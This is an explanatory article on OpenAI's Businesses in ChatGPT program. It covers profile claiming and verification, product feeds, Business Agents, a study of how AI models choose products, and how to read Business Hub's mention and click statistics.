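# Businesses in ChatGPT: OpenAI's Business Hub, verified profiles and Business Agents

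## What OpenAI launched and how businesses appear in ChatGPT

Businesses in ChatGPT is a program that lets companies manage part of what ChatGPT users see about them. OpenAI launched it in beta on 10 November 2026. ChatGPT's answers often name companies, for example when people ask which tent to buy or who sells a particular spare part. A company that joins gets a checkmark on its page inside ChatGPT and an account where it can edit its details and see some statistics. If it sells online in the United States, it may also be able to set up a chat assistant that answers customers.

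OpenAI argues that businesses should care about ChatGPT because of the size of its audience. Its launch announcement, *Introducing Businesses in ChatGPT*, puts that audience at 1.2 billion people a week. This is OpenAI's own figure, and it includes people who use ChatGPT for any purpose, such as schoolwork or programming. The number of people asking what to buy or where to buy it matters more to a shop, and is certainly smaller.

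### Profile, Hub and agent

The first feature shoppers see is the business profile, a page about a company that they can open from an answer. A blue checkmark means the company has claimed the page. *Businesses in ChatGPT Now Live* (Schwartz, 2026) lists a call or text message to the company's main number as one way to prove ownership.

Business Hub is a back-office tool that shoppers never see. A company's staff use it to claim the company's profile, correct its details and add a product feed, a structured file or data connection that lists what the company sells with prices and availability. It also shows them how often ChatGPT mentions the company and how many people click through to its website.

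The Business Agent is an optional chat assistant that a verified company can configure after claiming its profile. It answers customers in a labelled chat in ChatGPT, separate from their ordinary conversation. OpenAI's product page, *Businesses in ChatGPT*, describes an agent that works from the company's product and policy information under guidelines the company controls.

According to *OpenAI Launches Businesses In ChatGPT, Letting Companies Claim Profiles* (Kanchwala, 2026), Business Hub is open to eligible businesses in any market where ChatGPT is available, but Business Agents are limited to eligible e-commerce and online-service firms in the United States. A furniture shop in Lyon can therefore apply to claim its profile and read its figures, but it cannot publish an agent. A barber in Chicago presumably can't either, since a haircut is neither e-commerce nor an online service. Even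 firms in the right category may have to wait. Barry Schwartz, who edits the trade site Search Engine Roundtable and runs a web company in New York, could not open the agent builder in the days after the launch. According to the notice he quotes in *OpenAI ChatGPT Business Agent* (Schwartz, 2026), OpenAI was releasing the feature gradually to different types of business.

Both tools are free at launch but may not stay free. Benji Shomair, OpenAI's vice president of monetization, did not rule out a paid model when the trade publication Digiday asked, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Business Profiles and Customer Agents to ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI has announced no prices. It plans to add countries and business categories but has set no dates.

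### How a company gets into an answer

ChatGPT can name a company that hasn't joined the program. It was recommending shops well before November 2026, and it still names some whose owners have never heard of Business Hub. These recommendations appear in unpaid answers, which ChatGPT writes itself, unlike ads or a Business Agent's replies. A company can get into these answers in several ways.

One way a business can appear in ChatGPT is through the model's training. OpenAI trains the language model behind ChatGPT to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. Some of that writing is about shops. If thousands of pages mention Chewy, a large American online retailer of pet supplies, alongside dog food and home delivery, the model becomes likely to produce the name when someone asks where to order dog food.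 The model doesn't look anything up at that moment, and it contains no entry for Chewy that the company's employees could correct. Companies that people have written about a great deal are more likely to appear this way. Because the training text stops at some date, the information also becomes outdated, and it is unreliable for anything that changes from week to week, such as a price.

ChatGPT can search the web for current facts. It sends a query to a search provider, which returns pages, and the text of those pages is added to the input the model uses to write its answer. The answer includes citations that link to the pages ChatGPT used as sources. *How Do I Get My Business Mentioned in ChatGPT?*, a guide by the marketing agency Bigeye, says ChatGPT draws on the same sort of results that Google and Bing rely on, such as local listings, company websites and reviews. The guide also lists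 what ChatGPT supposedly prioritizes, including consistent business details across platforms and strong reviews on trusted sites. The list is plausible, but it comes from outside OpenAI, and marketing agencies sell help with these things.

A company can appear in an answer this way because of another site's page. For example, if ChatGPT finds a magazine's test of dog beds and the magazine's favourite comes from a small maker in Vermont, the answer may name the maker but link only to the magazine. Anyone reading the figures in Business Hub needs to distinguish between being named and being cited.

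ChatGPT's answers to questions about particular goods or places can also include structured data, either product records with a price and a seller or business listings with an address. Sellers provide some of the product data through feeds. *Getting your Business "On the Map" in Chatgpt*, an undated trade article from Search Engine World, reports that OpenAI uses the mapping company Mapbox for maps and business listings, and that ChatGPT shows some listings with a map preview. *ChatGPT Introduces Local Knowledge Panels for Businesses*, an undated article from the search-marketing agency Stan Ventures, describes a panel that opens on the right of the screen when a user clicks a business name or a map result. Early tests suggested that ChatGPT generates these panels automatically and that their contents may closely mirror Google Business Profile, the free listing that a business manages on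 Google. If so, a café owner who had only dealt with Google could already have had something close to a profile in ChatGPT without knowing it.

One answer can draw on all of this at once, and usually the citations are the only visible sign of where the information came from. Two people who ask the same question may see different shops, because the model generates text partly at random and search results change.

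A company that claims its profile gives ChatGPT one more source of information, which the company itself controls. OpenAI says only that ChatGPT "may use" the details and feeds a company supplies. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI also says that claiming a profile does not influence ChatGPT's independent recommendations or guarantee better placement. If that is right, an owner can hope for more accurate details when ChatGPT mentions the business, but can't count on it being mentioned more often.

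### One shopper, from question to checkout

Juozas Kaziukėnas, an e-commerce analyst, tried Chewy's agent and recorded a video of it within a week of the launch. Schwartz reported what Kaziukėnas found.

Suppose a dog owner asks ChatGPT where to order puppy toys. ChatGPT names a few shops, including Chewy, based on some mixture of training, search results and product data. The shops don't pay to be included, and Chewy doesn't need to have done anything to appear.

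Chewy's profile has a blue checkmark. Pointing at it shows the message "OpenAI verified that this profile is managed by an owner or authorized representative." The checkmark is not a rating of Chewy's goods or service.

The profile also has a "Start chat" button, which appears only because Chewy has created an agent. Pressing it moves the user from the ChatGPT conversation to a separate one with Chewy's agent. In OpenAI's example of such a chat, a customer comparing two products asks how they differ and which features fit. When Kaziukėnas asked for dog toys, the agent declined, replying, "I don't have a live Chewy product catalog connected."

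This is an odd reply from a pet shop, but it makes sense because the agent and ChatGPT draw on different sources. ChatGPT's unpaid answers can draw on the whole web, so they may well include toys that Chewy sells. The agent depends on what Chewy has supplied and, judging by its reply, had no link to the catalog. A shopper could therefore learn less from the shop's official agent than from the ChatGPT answer that led there. It is unclear how often this happens, since this was one exchange in the first week of a beta, and when Schwartz typed the same query, he could not reproduce what Kaziukėnas had seen.

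To buy something, the owner has to go to Chewy's website, where Chewy handles the order as it would any other. For now, ChatGPT sends buyers to the brand's own site (Constantin, *OpenAI lets businesses claim ChatGPT profiles and launch their own agents*, 2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026) links the program's focus on helping people find companies to OpenAI's decision to end an earlier checkout effort.

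Chewy's staff see totals in Business Hub, not the owner's questions. This visit may have added a mention, a profile view and a website click to those totals, which OpenAI displays only once there is enough activity to protect users' privacy.

Many shoppers will take a shorter path. Some will presumably click a link in the answer without opening the profile. Others will reach an agent from an ad, since companies can also buy ChatGPT ads that lead to their agents.

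### From the first sightings to the launch

Kaziukėnas noticed the first steps of an analytics tool for businesses as early as August 2026, before OpenAI had announced anything. He later found a banner reading "Claim your business in ChatGPT" and posted a screenshot on LinkedIn. Schwartz (2026) reported the find in *OpenAI Creating ChatGPT Tools For Business For Analytics & Citations* on 6 November, four days before OpenAI launched the program.

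The banner offered businesses a count of how often ChatGPT mentions them, a place to add products and keep their details current, and a "business agent" to answer customers' questions using context the business controls. Kaziukėnas understood the counts to be part of a larger Business Hub, open only to companies that had verified their ownership, for example by connecting a Shopify store. The launch included all of these features and the verification requirement.

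Schwartz compared the tool to Search Console, Google's free service that shows website owners how their pages perform in search. Search marketers are used to judging their work by clicks and wanted the same numbers from ChatGPT. In his launch-day report, Schwartz wrote "Yes, we get click data!" and gave more attention to the statistics than to the agents.

Constantin recounts that OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents in September, before it launched the free Business Agents. In the sponsored version, a paid ad leads to a business's agent.

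### ChatGPT Business and workspace agents

The program's name is easily confused with ChatGPT Business, a subscription that OpenAI sells to companies for their own employees. OpenAI describes ChatGPT Business as a secure workspace that brings together a firm's work, knowledge, team members and apps, and where staff can give ChatGPT tasks. Shoppers never see it. A retailer might pay for ChatGPT Business to help its buyers draft supplier emails, and separately claim a free profile so that ChatGPT gives customers the right opening hours.

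The word "agent" is confusing in the same way. Workspace agents are assistants that people inside an organisation build once and share with colleagues. IDM's *OpenAI workspace agents target enterprise AI race* describes them as able to keep context between sessions and connect to external applications. OpenAI released them as a research preview for subscribers to the ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu and Teachers plans, free until 6 May 2026 and on credit-based pricing after that. A workspace agent at Chewy might compile the week's complaints into a report for a manager, whereas Chewy's Business Agent talks to customers.

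A third offering with a similar name is the ChatGPT for small business program, which OpenAI announced in July 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing the ChatGPT for small business program* (2026) is about helping entrepreneurs use AI to run and grow their companies, with the owner as the user. OpenAI tells existing Enterprise customers and advertisers to ask their OpenAI representative about access to Business Hub, so a large company may well hear about its staff's workspace and its public profile from the same person.

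## Claiming a profile and supplying business information

ChatGPT may already have a page about a company even if its owner has never heard of Business Hub. To correct that page, someone has to show OpenAI that they represent the company. They can then edit the company's details and, if it sells goods, send OpenAI a list of its products. Claiming a page doesn't by itself make ChatGPT recommend a company more often, according to OpenAI, but supplying product data may.

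### Who can claim a profile

The person claiming a profile must own the business or have authority to represent it. Eligibility also depends on industry, location and "our verification and integrity checks", according to OpenAI's sign-up page, quoted in *Businesses gain ChatGPT click and mention counts in OpenAI's Business Hub* (Rijo, 2026). The integrity checks presumably keep out fraudulent companies. Charities can also claim profiles, and *How to Claim Your Nonprofit's Business Profile on ChatGPT* (Nonprofit Tech for Good, 2026) is a guide for them.

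At launch, businesses with premises, such as shops and restaurants, had fewer options than other businesses. They could claim only an existing listing in the United States, according to Makhana Mornings' *Claiming a business in ChatGPT is not buying visibility* (2026), published the day after the launch.

OpenAI has since loosened this a little. *Should we claim ChatGPT Business Hub for our local clients* (2026), a blog post by RecoRadar, which sells tools for tracking AI recommendations, quotes OpenAI's setup guide as of 1 December. By then owners could claim "some listings" outside the United States with a business phone number or website domain, but adding a new local listing was still "generally unavailable". The furniture shop in Lyon can therefore claim its showroom only if ChatGPT already lists it and offers one of those methods.

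### From the claim to the identity check

*How Crypto Companies Can Claim a ChatGPT Business Profile* (Stone, 2026) sets out steps that would be much the same for Tidewater Pets, an invented online shop that sells dog toys from Maine.

The owner signs in to ChatGPT, opens Business Hub and searches for the shop's name. If ChatGPT already has a page for Tidewater, the owner selects it. If not, the owner can add the shop as an online business. The account used to sign in becomes the profile's administrator, so an employee who uses a personal account could leave the company and keep control of the profile.

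Next comes proof of a connection to the business. Depending on the listing, OpenAI offers some of these methods:

- a code sent by text or automated call to the business's phone
- a code sent to a business email address
- a link to the company's Shopify account
- a short line of text, known as a TXT record, added to the settings of the company's web domain

The TXT record works because only someone who controls the domain can add it. It is also the method most likely to go wrong. Stone warns that many domain providers add the domain name to the record automatically, so if an owner types the full name, the domain appears twice and the check fails. Changes can take time to appear, and adding a second record while waiting doesn't help.

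OpenAI then reviews the claim and emails the owner the result. The owner next goes through a separate identity check by Persona, a company that verifies identities for other firms. Persona may ask for a government ID, business registration details or proof of authority to act for the company.

Komando (2026), in *How to claim your business in ChatGPT*, advertises a "60-second setup" followed by an ID check, which seems to take most of the effort. In a forum post quoted by RecoRadar, Elizabeth Rule of the marketing agency Sterling Sky said her clients went through "a pretty thorough verification process with a video showing their face". They also had to supply a government business number and an ID such as a passport. The agency couldn't do this for them, but once a client has passed, an administrator can add the agency to the profile from inside Business Hub.

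Makhana Mornings reports that a business needs Persona's approval before it can publish changes, connect a product feed, see its figures or create an agent. But RecoRadar quotes OpenAI as saying on 3 December only that a feature "may still ask" for the Persona check after an owner has verified a website or connected Shopify. In either case, proving control of a phone line may not be enough to use these features.

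OpenAI offers three groups quicker ways to claim a profile. Enterprise customers and advertisers can claim through the OpenAI representative they already deal with. Merchants on Shopify, a company whose software runs online shops, can connect their store from Business Hub or from Shopify's admin pages. OpenAI says connecting the store will "streamline verification". A business such as Tidewater could claim its profile without Shopify.

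### What the blue checkmark certifies

Makhana Mornings reports that a claim alone does not produce the checkmark, so the Persona check matters for the checkmark too. The message behind the checkmark on Chewy's profile indicates only that an owner or authorized representative manages the page. This verification makes it harder for a stranger to take over Chewy's page and change the phone number.

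Verification doesn't include a test purchase to check that orders arrive. A properly registered company run by its real owner can still sell bad goods or refuse refunds. This limit matters especially in Stone's example, where someone considering a crypto exchange asks ChatGPT whether it is "legit". The checkmark helps that person tell the exchange from an impostor with a similar name, but it doesn't show whether the exchange will return a customer's money.

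The mark doesn't guarantee every line on the page either. According to Makhana Mornings, OpenAI's terms let it use other sources too, and claiming a profile doesn't give a company exclusive control over the listing.

OpenAI has one policy on which businesses can join the program and another on which goods can appear in its shopping results, and an owner has to satisfy both to list products. Under the goods policy, *Commerce policies* (updated on 29 September 2026), sellers can't list alcohol, tobacco, nicotine, firearms, prescription medicines, health supplements, adult products or gambling services. OpenAI also excludes recalled products, in-game currency and live animals, so Tidewater could list its rope toys but not a puppy.

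A business may be able to claim a profile even if its products are ineligible for OpenAI's shopping results. For example, Stone treats crypto companies as able to claim profiles, although OpenAI excludes crypto sales from those results.

### What a company can edit, and what goes in a product feed

An owner can correct simple details such as the company's name, category, services, phone number, website and opening hours. Without these corrections, ChatGPT might wrongly tell customers that a shop is open on Sundays, as Komando's headline suggests.

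A catalog of several thousand products needs a feed, with one row for each item a customer can buy. OpenAI's *Product feed schema* defines nine columns that describe the product and two that give the market. Here is an entry for one of Tidewater's toys.

| Field | What it contains | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| `item_id` | A permanent ID for this item | ROPE-M-RED |
| `title` | The product's name, with its size or color | Cotton rope toy for puppies, medium, red |
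| `description` | Plain facts about the item | Knotted cotton rope, 30 cm long. Machine washable. |
| `url` | The product's own web page | The address of the toy's page |
| `brand` | The brand shown on that page | Tidewater |
| `seller_name` | The company making the offer | Tidewater Pets |
| `image_url` | The main picture of this version | The address of a photo of the red toy |
| `availability` | Stock status | in_stock |
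| `price` | The regular price and currency | 12.00 USD |
| `target_countries` | Where the seller offers it | US |
| `store_country` | Where the seller is | US |

If the toy also comes in large, that version gets a separate row with its own ID, price and stock status. ChatGPT uses a shared group ID to identify the two rows as sizes of the same toy. Sellers can add optional fields, such as a sale price, barcode number, dimensions, return terms, number of reviews and average star rating.

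Every row in the feed needs a public product page, so a seller without a website can't fill in a usable feed, though they may be able to claim a profile by phone.

A blank shipping price means the cost is unknown, while a zero means delivery is free. If a seller leaves out an item's condition, ChatGPT may treat the item as new, so a second-hand shop has to mark its goods as used. OpenAI rejects any row with a missing or unrecognizable stock status.

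According to OpenAI's *Submit product feeds*, the seller can upload the file by hand, put it at a web address for OpenAI to collect, or send it by SFTP, a secure way to move files between computers. Each delivery contains the complete catalog. OpenAI's *Overview* of feed uploads recommends sending a new file at least daily.

Small sellers have only recently gained access to feeds. According to an earlier version of the documentation, OpenAI's *Agentic Commerce*, only approved partners could use them, but any eligible business can now start in Business Hub. Standard uploads still target the United States, whatever country the seller enters in the file, and OpenAI has to approve any other market. A French seller's feed might therefore do little to reach customers in France, even if the seller has a verified profile.

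Shopify merchants may not need to build a file. Rijo reports that eligible products from Shopify stores already reach ChatGPT through Shopify Catalog, the company's shared database of merchants' goods. Prices and stock levels arrive automatically, and merchants who connect a store to Business Hub review the imported information. Some of these products must have been in ChatGPT before the merchants claimed a profile.

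Shopify has its own reasons to promote this. According to Rijo, it told investors on 3 November that orders from AI searches had risen to 3.3 times the previous year's level, but it didn't disclose the starting figure.

### Whether better data means more recommendations

According to OpenAI's setup guide, as quoted by RecoRadar, "Claiming a profile or disputing ownership doesn't change its visibility in ChatGPT." RecoRadar checked 15 local businesses in October 2026, before anyone could claim a profile, and ChatGPT named the business in question in 40 of 90 answers.

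This statement covers only the act of claiming. OpenAI's earlier documentation suggests that the information a company sends afterwards can affect ranking. In *Agentic Commerce*, written before the launch, OpenAI told merchants that recommended feed attributes such as images, reviews and performance signals "improve ranking, relevance, and user trust". Both statements can be true, because OpenAI may give no bonus for a verified owner but still rank products by what it knows about them, including what it learns from a feed.

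ChatGPT's shopping results show some sign of this. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Shopping Results Lean Hard On Product Feeds*, reported in September that ChatGPT was drawing more of its product picks from sources with feeds, and that the visibility of individual stores had also shifted. This doesn't show that a feed would help Tidewater, because large retailers may have been more likely both to have a feed and to be recommended regardless. Testing the effect of feeds would require giving them to a random selection of similar shops and comparing those shops with the rest.

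Supplying specific product details probably helps ChatGPT match products to requests. If a customer asks for a machine-washable puppy toy, ChatGPT can match Tidewater's toy to the request only if it has information that the toy is machine-washable. Alhena's *ChatGPT Shopping Product Feed*, a guide from a software vendor, recommends describing materials, dimensions and compatibility rather than using adjectives. That seems sensible even if it has no effect on ranking, since customers need those facts too.

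### An experiment on what AI models choose to buy

Generative engine optimization, or GEO, is marketers' term for trying to appear more often in AI answers. Much of the advice on GEO comes from firms that sell it. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) provide more careful evidence in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* They ran randomized experiments on which products AI models select, then tested whether a seller could change the result by rewriting a description.

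The researchers built a mock online store whose results page shows eight products in two rows of four. An AI model looks at the page and picks one product to buy for a typical person. The products came from real Amazon listings in eight categories, including toothpaste, staplers and washing machines. The main tests used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

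For each category, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, star ratings, numbers of reviews and badges such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick". Because the changes were random, the researchers could measure the effect of each one separately from the quality of the product.

To do so they used a conditional logit, a standard statistical model of choice. It gives each product $j$ a score $U_j$, which adds up the contributions of its price, rating, position and so on. The chance that the AI picks the product is then

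$$P(j) = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8} e^{U_k}}$$

so a product does well if its score is high compared with the other seven.

For GPT-4.1, an extra star of rating adds 8.3 to the score, so an extra tenth of a star adds 0.83 and multiplies the odds of selection by $e^{0.83}$, or about 2.3. If GPT-4.1 picked a product 10% of the time, its odds would rise from 1 to 9 to 2.3 to 9, which means the model would pick it about 20% of the time. By the same formula, cutting the price by a tenth instead would raise the selection rate from 10% to only about 11.6%.

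Badges also changed the figure for a product. The "Overall Pick" badge, which signals the store's endorsement, raised it from 10% to 19.9% with GPT-4.1 and to 42.6% with Gemini. The "Sponsored" badge lowered it to about 8% with both models.

A product's position on the page had a large effect that is hard to justify. All three models preferred the top row, but GPT-4.1 favored the first column and Claude the middle two. With either GPT-4.1 or Claude, a product in the top row could cost roughly twice as much as the same product in the bottom row and sell equally well. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. The order still mattered when the researchers replaced the page with a plain text list of product data, which is closer to what a feed supplies.

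A seller with a Business Hub account can rewrite its descriptions, but it can't choose its position in ChatGPT's results. To test the effect of rewriting, researchers first had an AI model choose among the eight products 200 times. They then picked one product and asked a second AI to rewrite its description without inventing features or adding irrelevant keywords. Finally, they repeated the 200 trials with the new text and the same shuffled positions.

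The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 4.8 with Gemini and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. The rewrite made no statistically significant difference in three quarters of the combinations of product and model, but in the rest the effect could be large. One mousepad gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1.

The result gives Tidewater's owner some reason to spend the weekend rewriting descriptions, but several things make the gains in ChatGPT harder to predict. The AI that rewrote the descriptions had access to every competitor's share of purchases, which Business Hub doesn't provide. Only one seller changed its text, and if all eight did so, much of the advantage might cancel out. Model updates can also change which products are chosen. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favoring the bottom row to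 favoring the top, and its choice of products shifted too.

The experiment also gave the model all eight products at the start. In ChatGPT, a small shop first has to appear in the material that ChatGPT uses to write its answer. This is probably the larger obstacle for a little-known seller, and polishing a description may do little to overcome it.

A difference of a tenth of a star in ratings had a large effect on all three models, and sellers fill in the star rating and review count themselves. If ChatGPT gives ratings similar weight, dishonest sellers have an obvious reason to inflate them. OpenAI prohibits fake reviews and requires the rating and count to describe the same set of reviews, but the risk of inflated ratings depends largely on how well it enforces these rules.

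### When the information is wrong

Outdated prices will probably be the most common problem. Suppose Tidewater sends its file at six each morning and ends a sale at noon. The feed still contains the sale price until the next file arrives. An end date in the file doesn't help, because OpenAI doesn't use end dates to change prices. The seller has to send the new price when it takes effect.

According to OpenAI's pre-launch documentation, larger merchants could send their full catalog once a day and then correct individual items through an API, a direct connection between the two companies' software. A merchant OpenAI had already approved for file uploads asked on its developer forum how to turn on the API for same-day updates, in a post titled *How can merchants enable product feed API access?* The public documentation explained the API's commands but not how to get permission to use them.

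A stale price in the feed won't normally change what the customer pays, because the merchant's live website checks the current offer when the customer acts on it, according to OpenAI's *Submit product feeds*. But a customer who expects to pay $9 and finds a price of $12 will probably blame the shop.

The feed and the website can also disagree for other reasons, such as a mistake in the software that produces the file. OpenAI describes the full file as the "source of truth" for the catalog, but ChatGPT can also use other retail sources and the public web. Its answer might contain the feed's price, the website's price or an old price from someone else's page, and correcting the feed fixes only the first.

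Alhena explains that OpenAI matches products from one file to the next by ID, so a shop that generates new IDs with every export appears to have replaced its whole catalog. The owner would see nothing wrong, since the products and prices look correct.

Wrong and duplicate profiles are harder to fix than wrong prices. Owners can delete only unpublished drafts, and OpenAI automatically publishes new profiles created through Persona when it approves them. A claim covers one location, so claiming a chain's main brand doesn't claim its branches. An owner who can't find the existing profile might create a duplicate, perhaps under the company's legal name instead of the name customers see. Searching under every name the business uses before adding a profile helps avoid this.

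False claims are the most serious risk, because someone who succeeds can change the phone number that customers see. A former employee who still has access to the company's email could pass the first check. The identity check is harder to pass, since Persona can ask for proof of authority as well as a passport. It is unknown how often false claims get through, but the real owner can dispute ownership with OpenAI.

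A fraudster may find it easier to deceive the owner than to deceive OpenAI. Stone expects fake emails warning that a listing will be suspended unless the owner follows a link to "re-verify". Owners have a reason to believe such an email because they recently sent photos of their ID to a company they may not have heard of. Stone advises owners to open Business Hub directly, never through a link in a message.

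## What the mention and click figures measure

Business Hub is the first OpenAI product to give ordinary businesses counts of their mentions and clicks in unpaid answers. Before the launch, marketers paid outside firms to estimate these numbers. The new counts are easy to misread because "mention" has a narrower meaning in Business Hub than in ordinary speech, and because a small shop's monthly clicks can rise or fall by a third through chance alone.

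### The figures on the dashboard

The dashboard has two tabs, Brand insights and Agent insights. Agent insights is presumably useful only to companies with a Business Agent. According to Everything-PR's *ChatGPT Business Hub* (2026), the Brand insights tab shows total mentions, profile views and website clicks, a chart of mentions over time, and the top five discovery topics.

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
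|---|---|---|
| Mentions | For an online business, ChatGPT's references to its website | Whether ChatGPT recommended the business |
| Profile views | Presumably, each time someone opens the business profile | Why they opened it |
| Website clicks | Clicks in ChatGPT on links to the company's site | Whether the page loaded, and whether the person bought anything |
| Discovery topics | Common themes of the conversations in which ChatGPT cites the site | The questions people typed |

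A website click doesn't always lead to a visit. Someone may click a link to Tidewater Pets, the invented dog-toy shop in Maine, and close the tab before the page loads. OpenAI would count the click, but the shop's own analytics software wouldn't, because it runs on the page. The two totals are therefore likely to differ somewhat.

Even a real visit may do the shop little good if the link leads to an unhelpful page. A 2026 report by the search consultancy Previsible found that about a quarter of visits from ChatGPT landed on the wrong page, according to a summary by the software vendor Insites. The shop can check for this in its own analytics, which usually record the page a visitor arrived on.

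Staff can view the figures for the past seven days or the past 28. The 28-day window always contains four of each day of the week, so a shop that is busiest at weekends can compare one period fairly with the next. But the window moves forward every day, so if the total rises overnight from 690 to 700, the cause may be a good day yesterday or a bad day four weeks ago that is no longer counted. To compare two separate periods, the owner has to write down the total and check again 28 days later.

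A very small business may see no figures because of OpenAI's privacy thresholds. Everything-PR reports that OpenAI hasn't said what these thresholds are. Without them, a business owner might be able to identify a single customer. Suppose a shop had one click in a month, and the only discovery topic was toys for dogs recovering from surgery. If a customer had phoned that month about a dog's operation, the owner could guess who had been talking to ChatGPT.

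A blank therefore doesn't necessarily mean zero, as noted in *ChatGPT「Business Hub」、日本の会社に今できること* (日高, 2026), a Japanese marketing agency's guide to the Hub. An owner who records each blank month as zero will underestimate the shop's average. The first visible figure can also look like a sudden success when the shop has only moved from just below the threshold to just above it.

### What counts as a mention

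Sources disagree about what the mention count measures. Juozas Kaziukėnas, who found the tool before its launch, understood it to count every time a business appeared in a ChatGPT response. The day after the launch, Everything-PR described it as the number of times ChatGPT named the business. But Semrush, which sells search-marketing tools, warns in *ChatGPT Business Hub now shows mentions and clicks* that a brand name alone doesn't count.

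Semrush appears to be right, at least for online businesses. OpenAI's help article, which 日高 checked on 24 November, defines a mention for these businesses as a reference by ChatGPT to the business's website. The article is the best evidence available because it comes from OpenAI and is more recent than the launch-week reports.

The rule leads to some surprising results. Here is how it would probably apply to different answers about dog toys.

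| What ChatGPT's answer contains | Does Tidewater get a mention? |
|---|---|
| Tidewater's name in plain text, with no link | No |
| A citation that links to a page on Tidewater's site | Yes |
| A recommendation of Tidewater that cites only a magazine's review | Probably not |
| Washing instructions that cite Tidewater's site but don't name the shop in the text | Probably yes |
| A product card that links to Tidewater's page for the toy | Unclear, but plausible |
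| Tidewater's name, linked only to its profile inside ChatGPT | Unclear |

The product card is hard to classify because it isn't a citation in the usual sense. ChatGPT may build it from a product feed without using Tidewater's web page as a source, but a card that links to the toy's page still refers to the shop's website in some sense.

This definition can't work for every company, because a café without a website would never get a mention, however often ChatGPT recommended it. OpenAI presumably counts appearances of local businesses in some other way, so a café's mentions and an online shop's may not be comparable.

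Among online businesses, the rule favors those whose websites ChatGPT uses as sources. A famous brand may do worse than expected, because ChatGPT can recommend it from training without linking to anything. A manufacturer that sells through other shops may also do worse, because if ChatGPT recommends its dog bed and links to Chewy, the mention goes to Chewy. A small shop with a good page on cleaning rope toys could collect hundreds of mentions in answers to people who already own them.

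A mention can also be unfavorable. If ChatGPT cited Tidewater's returns page while warning a customer that the shop doesn't refund chewed toys, that would count the same as a recommendation under OpenAI's definition.

### Working through 690 mentions and 24 clicks

The best-known figures from Business Hub so far are 690 mentions and 24 clicks in 28 days. Rijo gives them in the caption of the lead image in his launch report, without saying whose account they describe. They are probably an illustration by OpenAI rather than a real company's results. Everything-PR contrasts the first live dashboards with "OpenAI's own example", which is most likely this one.

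The click-through rate is the number of clicks divided by the number of mentions:

$$\frac{24}{690} \approx 3.5\%$$

There were about 29 mentions for every click, but this rate is imprecise because it is based on only 24 clicks. Even if many people saw links to a shop every month and each had the same small chance of clicking, the number of clicks would vary from month to month, much as the number of heads varies between sets of 100 tosses of the same coin.

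Statisticians usually describe counts like this with the Poisson distribution, in which the typical variation is about the square root of the average, or about 4.9 clicks for an average of 24. Using the usual 95% range, a count of 24 is consistent with a long-run average of about 15 to 36 clicks a month. With 690 mentions, the underlying click-through rate is therefore between about 2.2% and 5.2%.

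Suppose the owner then rewrites the shop's product descriptions and gets 33 clicks in the next 28 days, nine more than before and a rise of 38%. Even if the underlying click rate had not changed, two such months would differ by at least nine clicks about a quarter of the time. The second month's total would have to reach about 40, or fall to about 12, for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

The seven-day view is worse for this purpose, and a weekly click-through rate is close to useless for a shop of this size. A quarter of 24 clicks is six, and a count of six is consistent with a long-run average anywhere from about two to 13 a week.

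Even these ranges are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats each click as independent. One keen customer may click five times in an evening, and a popular video about puppies may lead many people to ask ChatGPT the same question. Chance affects large companies' figures much less. With 2,400 clicks a month, the 95% range is only about 4% either way, so a change of 10% would be worth investigating.

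It is also unclear which clicks the rate includes. A person can reach a company's website from a link in an answer, or open the company's profile first and click through from there. If OpenAI includes clicks from the profile, the rate doesn't strictly measure how often people click after seeing a mention.

Several people shared their dashboards on launch day, and according to Everything-PR their click-through rates were much lower than the one in OpenAI's example. A company with 690 mentions and seven clicks, a rate of 1%, therefore doesn't necessarily have a problem with its website. But the early results may not be typical of shops either, because people who post results from a new analytics tool on its first day are probably mostly marketers. ChatGPT is more likely to cite a marketing agency's site for information than for something to buy, and a reader who gets the information from the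 answer has little reason to click.

A low rate can also leave out some sales. Someone who reads about Tidewater in ChatGPT on Monday may type the shop's address into a browser on Thursday and buy something. The website clicks wouldn't include that visit, and the shop's analytics wouldn't connect the sale with ChatGPT.

### How repeat appearances change the rate

A click-through rate also depends on how OpenAI counts a link that appears more than once. An earlier confidential report, of a kind OpenAI provided to a small group of publishers, counted "distinct conversation impressions". One large publisher's top page had 185,000 of these in a month and 3,800 clicks, a rate of about 2%. *ChatGPT builds mention and click charts for verified businesses* (Rijo, 2026) takes these figures from Vincent Terrasi's December 2025 article in Search Engine Journal.

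The meaning of "distinct" affects the rate much more than chance does. With numbers this large, the 95% range runs only from about 2.0% to 2.1%.

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT about dog beds and then asks three follow-up questions. All four answers link to the same magazine article, and the person clicks the link once. The article's click rate is 100% if OpenAI counts one impression per conversation, but 25% if it counts all four appearances.

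For the publisher's page, let $r$ be the average number of times the link appeared in each conversation. If the number of clicks stays the same, the rate per appearance is

$$\frac{3{,}800}{185{,}000 \times r}$$

The rate would be 1.0% with two appearances per conversation and 0.7% with three. Clicks might also rise a little, since some people click the same link twice, but probably not as fast as appearances.

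It is unclear which method Business Hub uses. Before the launch, Kaziukėnas described the tool as counting appearances in responses, which suggests that four answers naming a company in one conversation would count as four mentions. If so, companies whose products people discuss at length with ChatGPT will tend to have lower click-through rates than companies it mentions once, even if their customers are just as likely to visit.

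The 3.5% and 2% rates are therefore weak evidence that people click more on businesses than on articles. The first rate probably comes from an illustration, the second is for a single very successful page, and OpenAI may have counted appearances differently in each. The same caution applies to any agency that offers an "average ChatGPT click-through rate" without explaining how it calculated the rate.

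### Why the figures can't explain a rise or fall

Business Hub doesn't show what people asked, who they were, how often ChatGPT mentioned rival companies or how a company ranks against them. Kaziukėnas concluded from the early version that companies couldn't tell from the charts why mentions or clicks rise or fall, and this still seems right.

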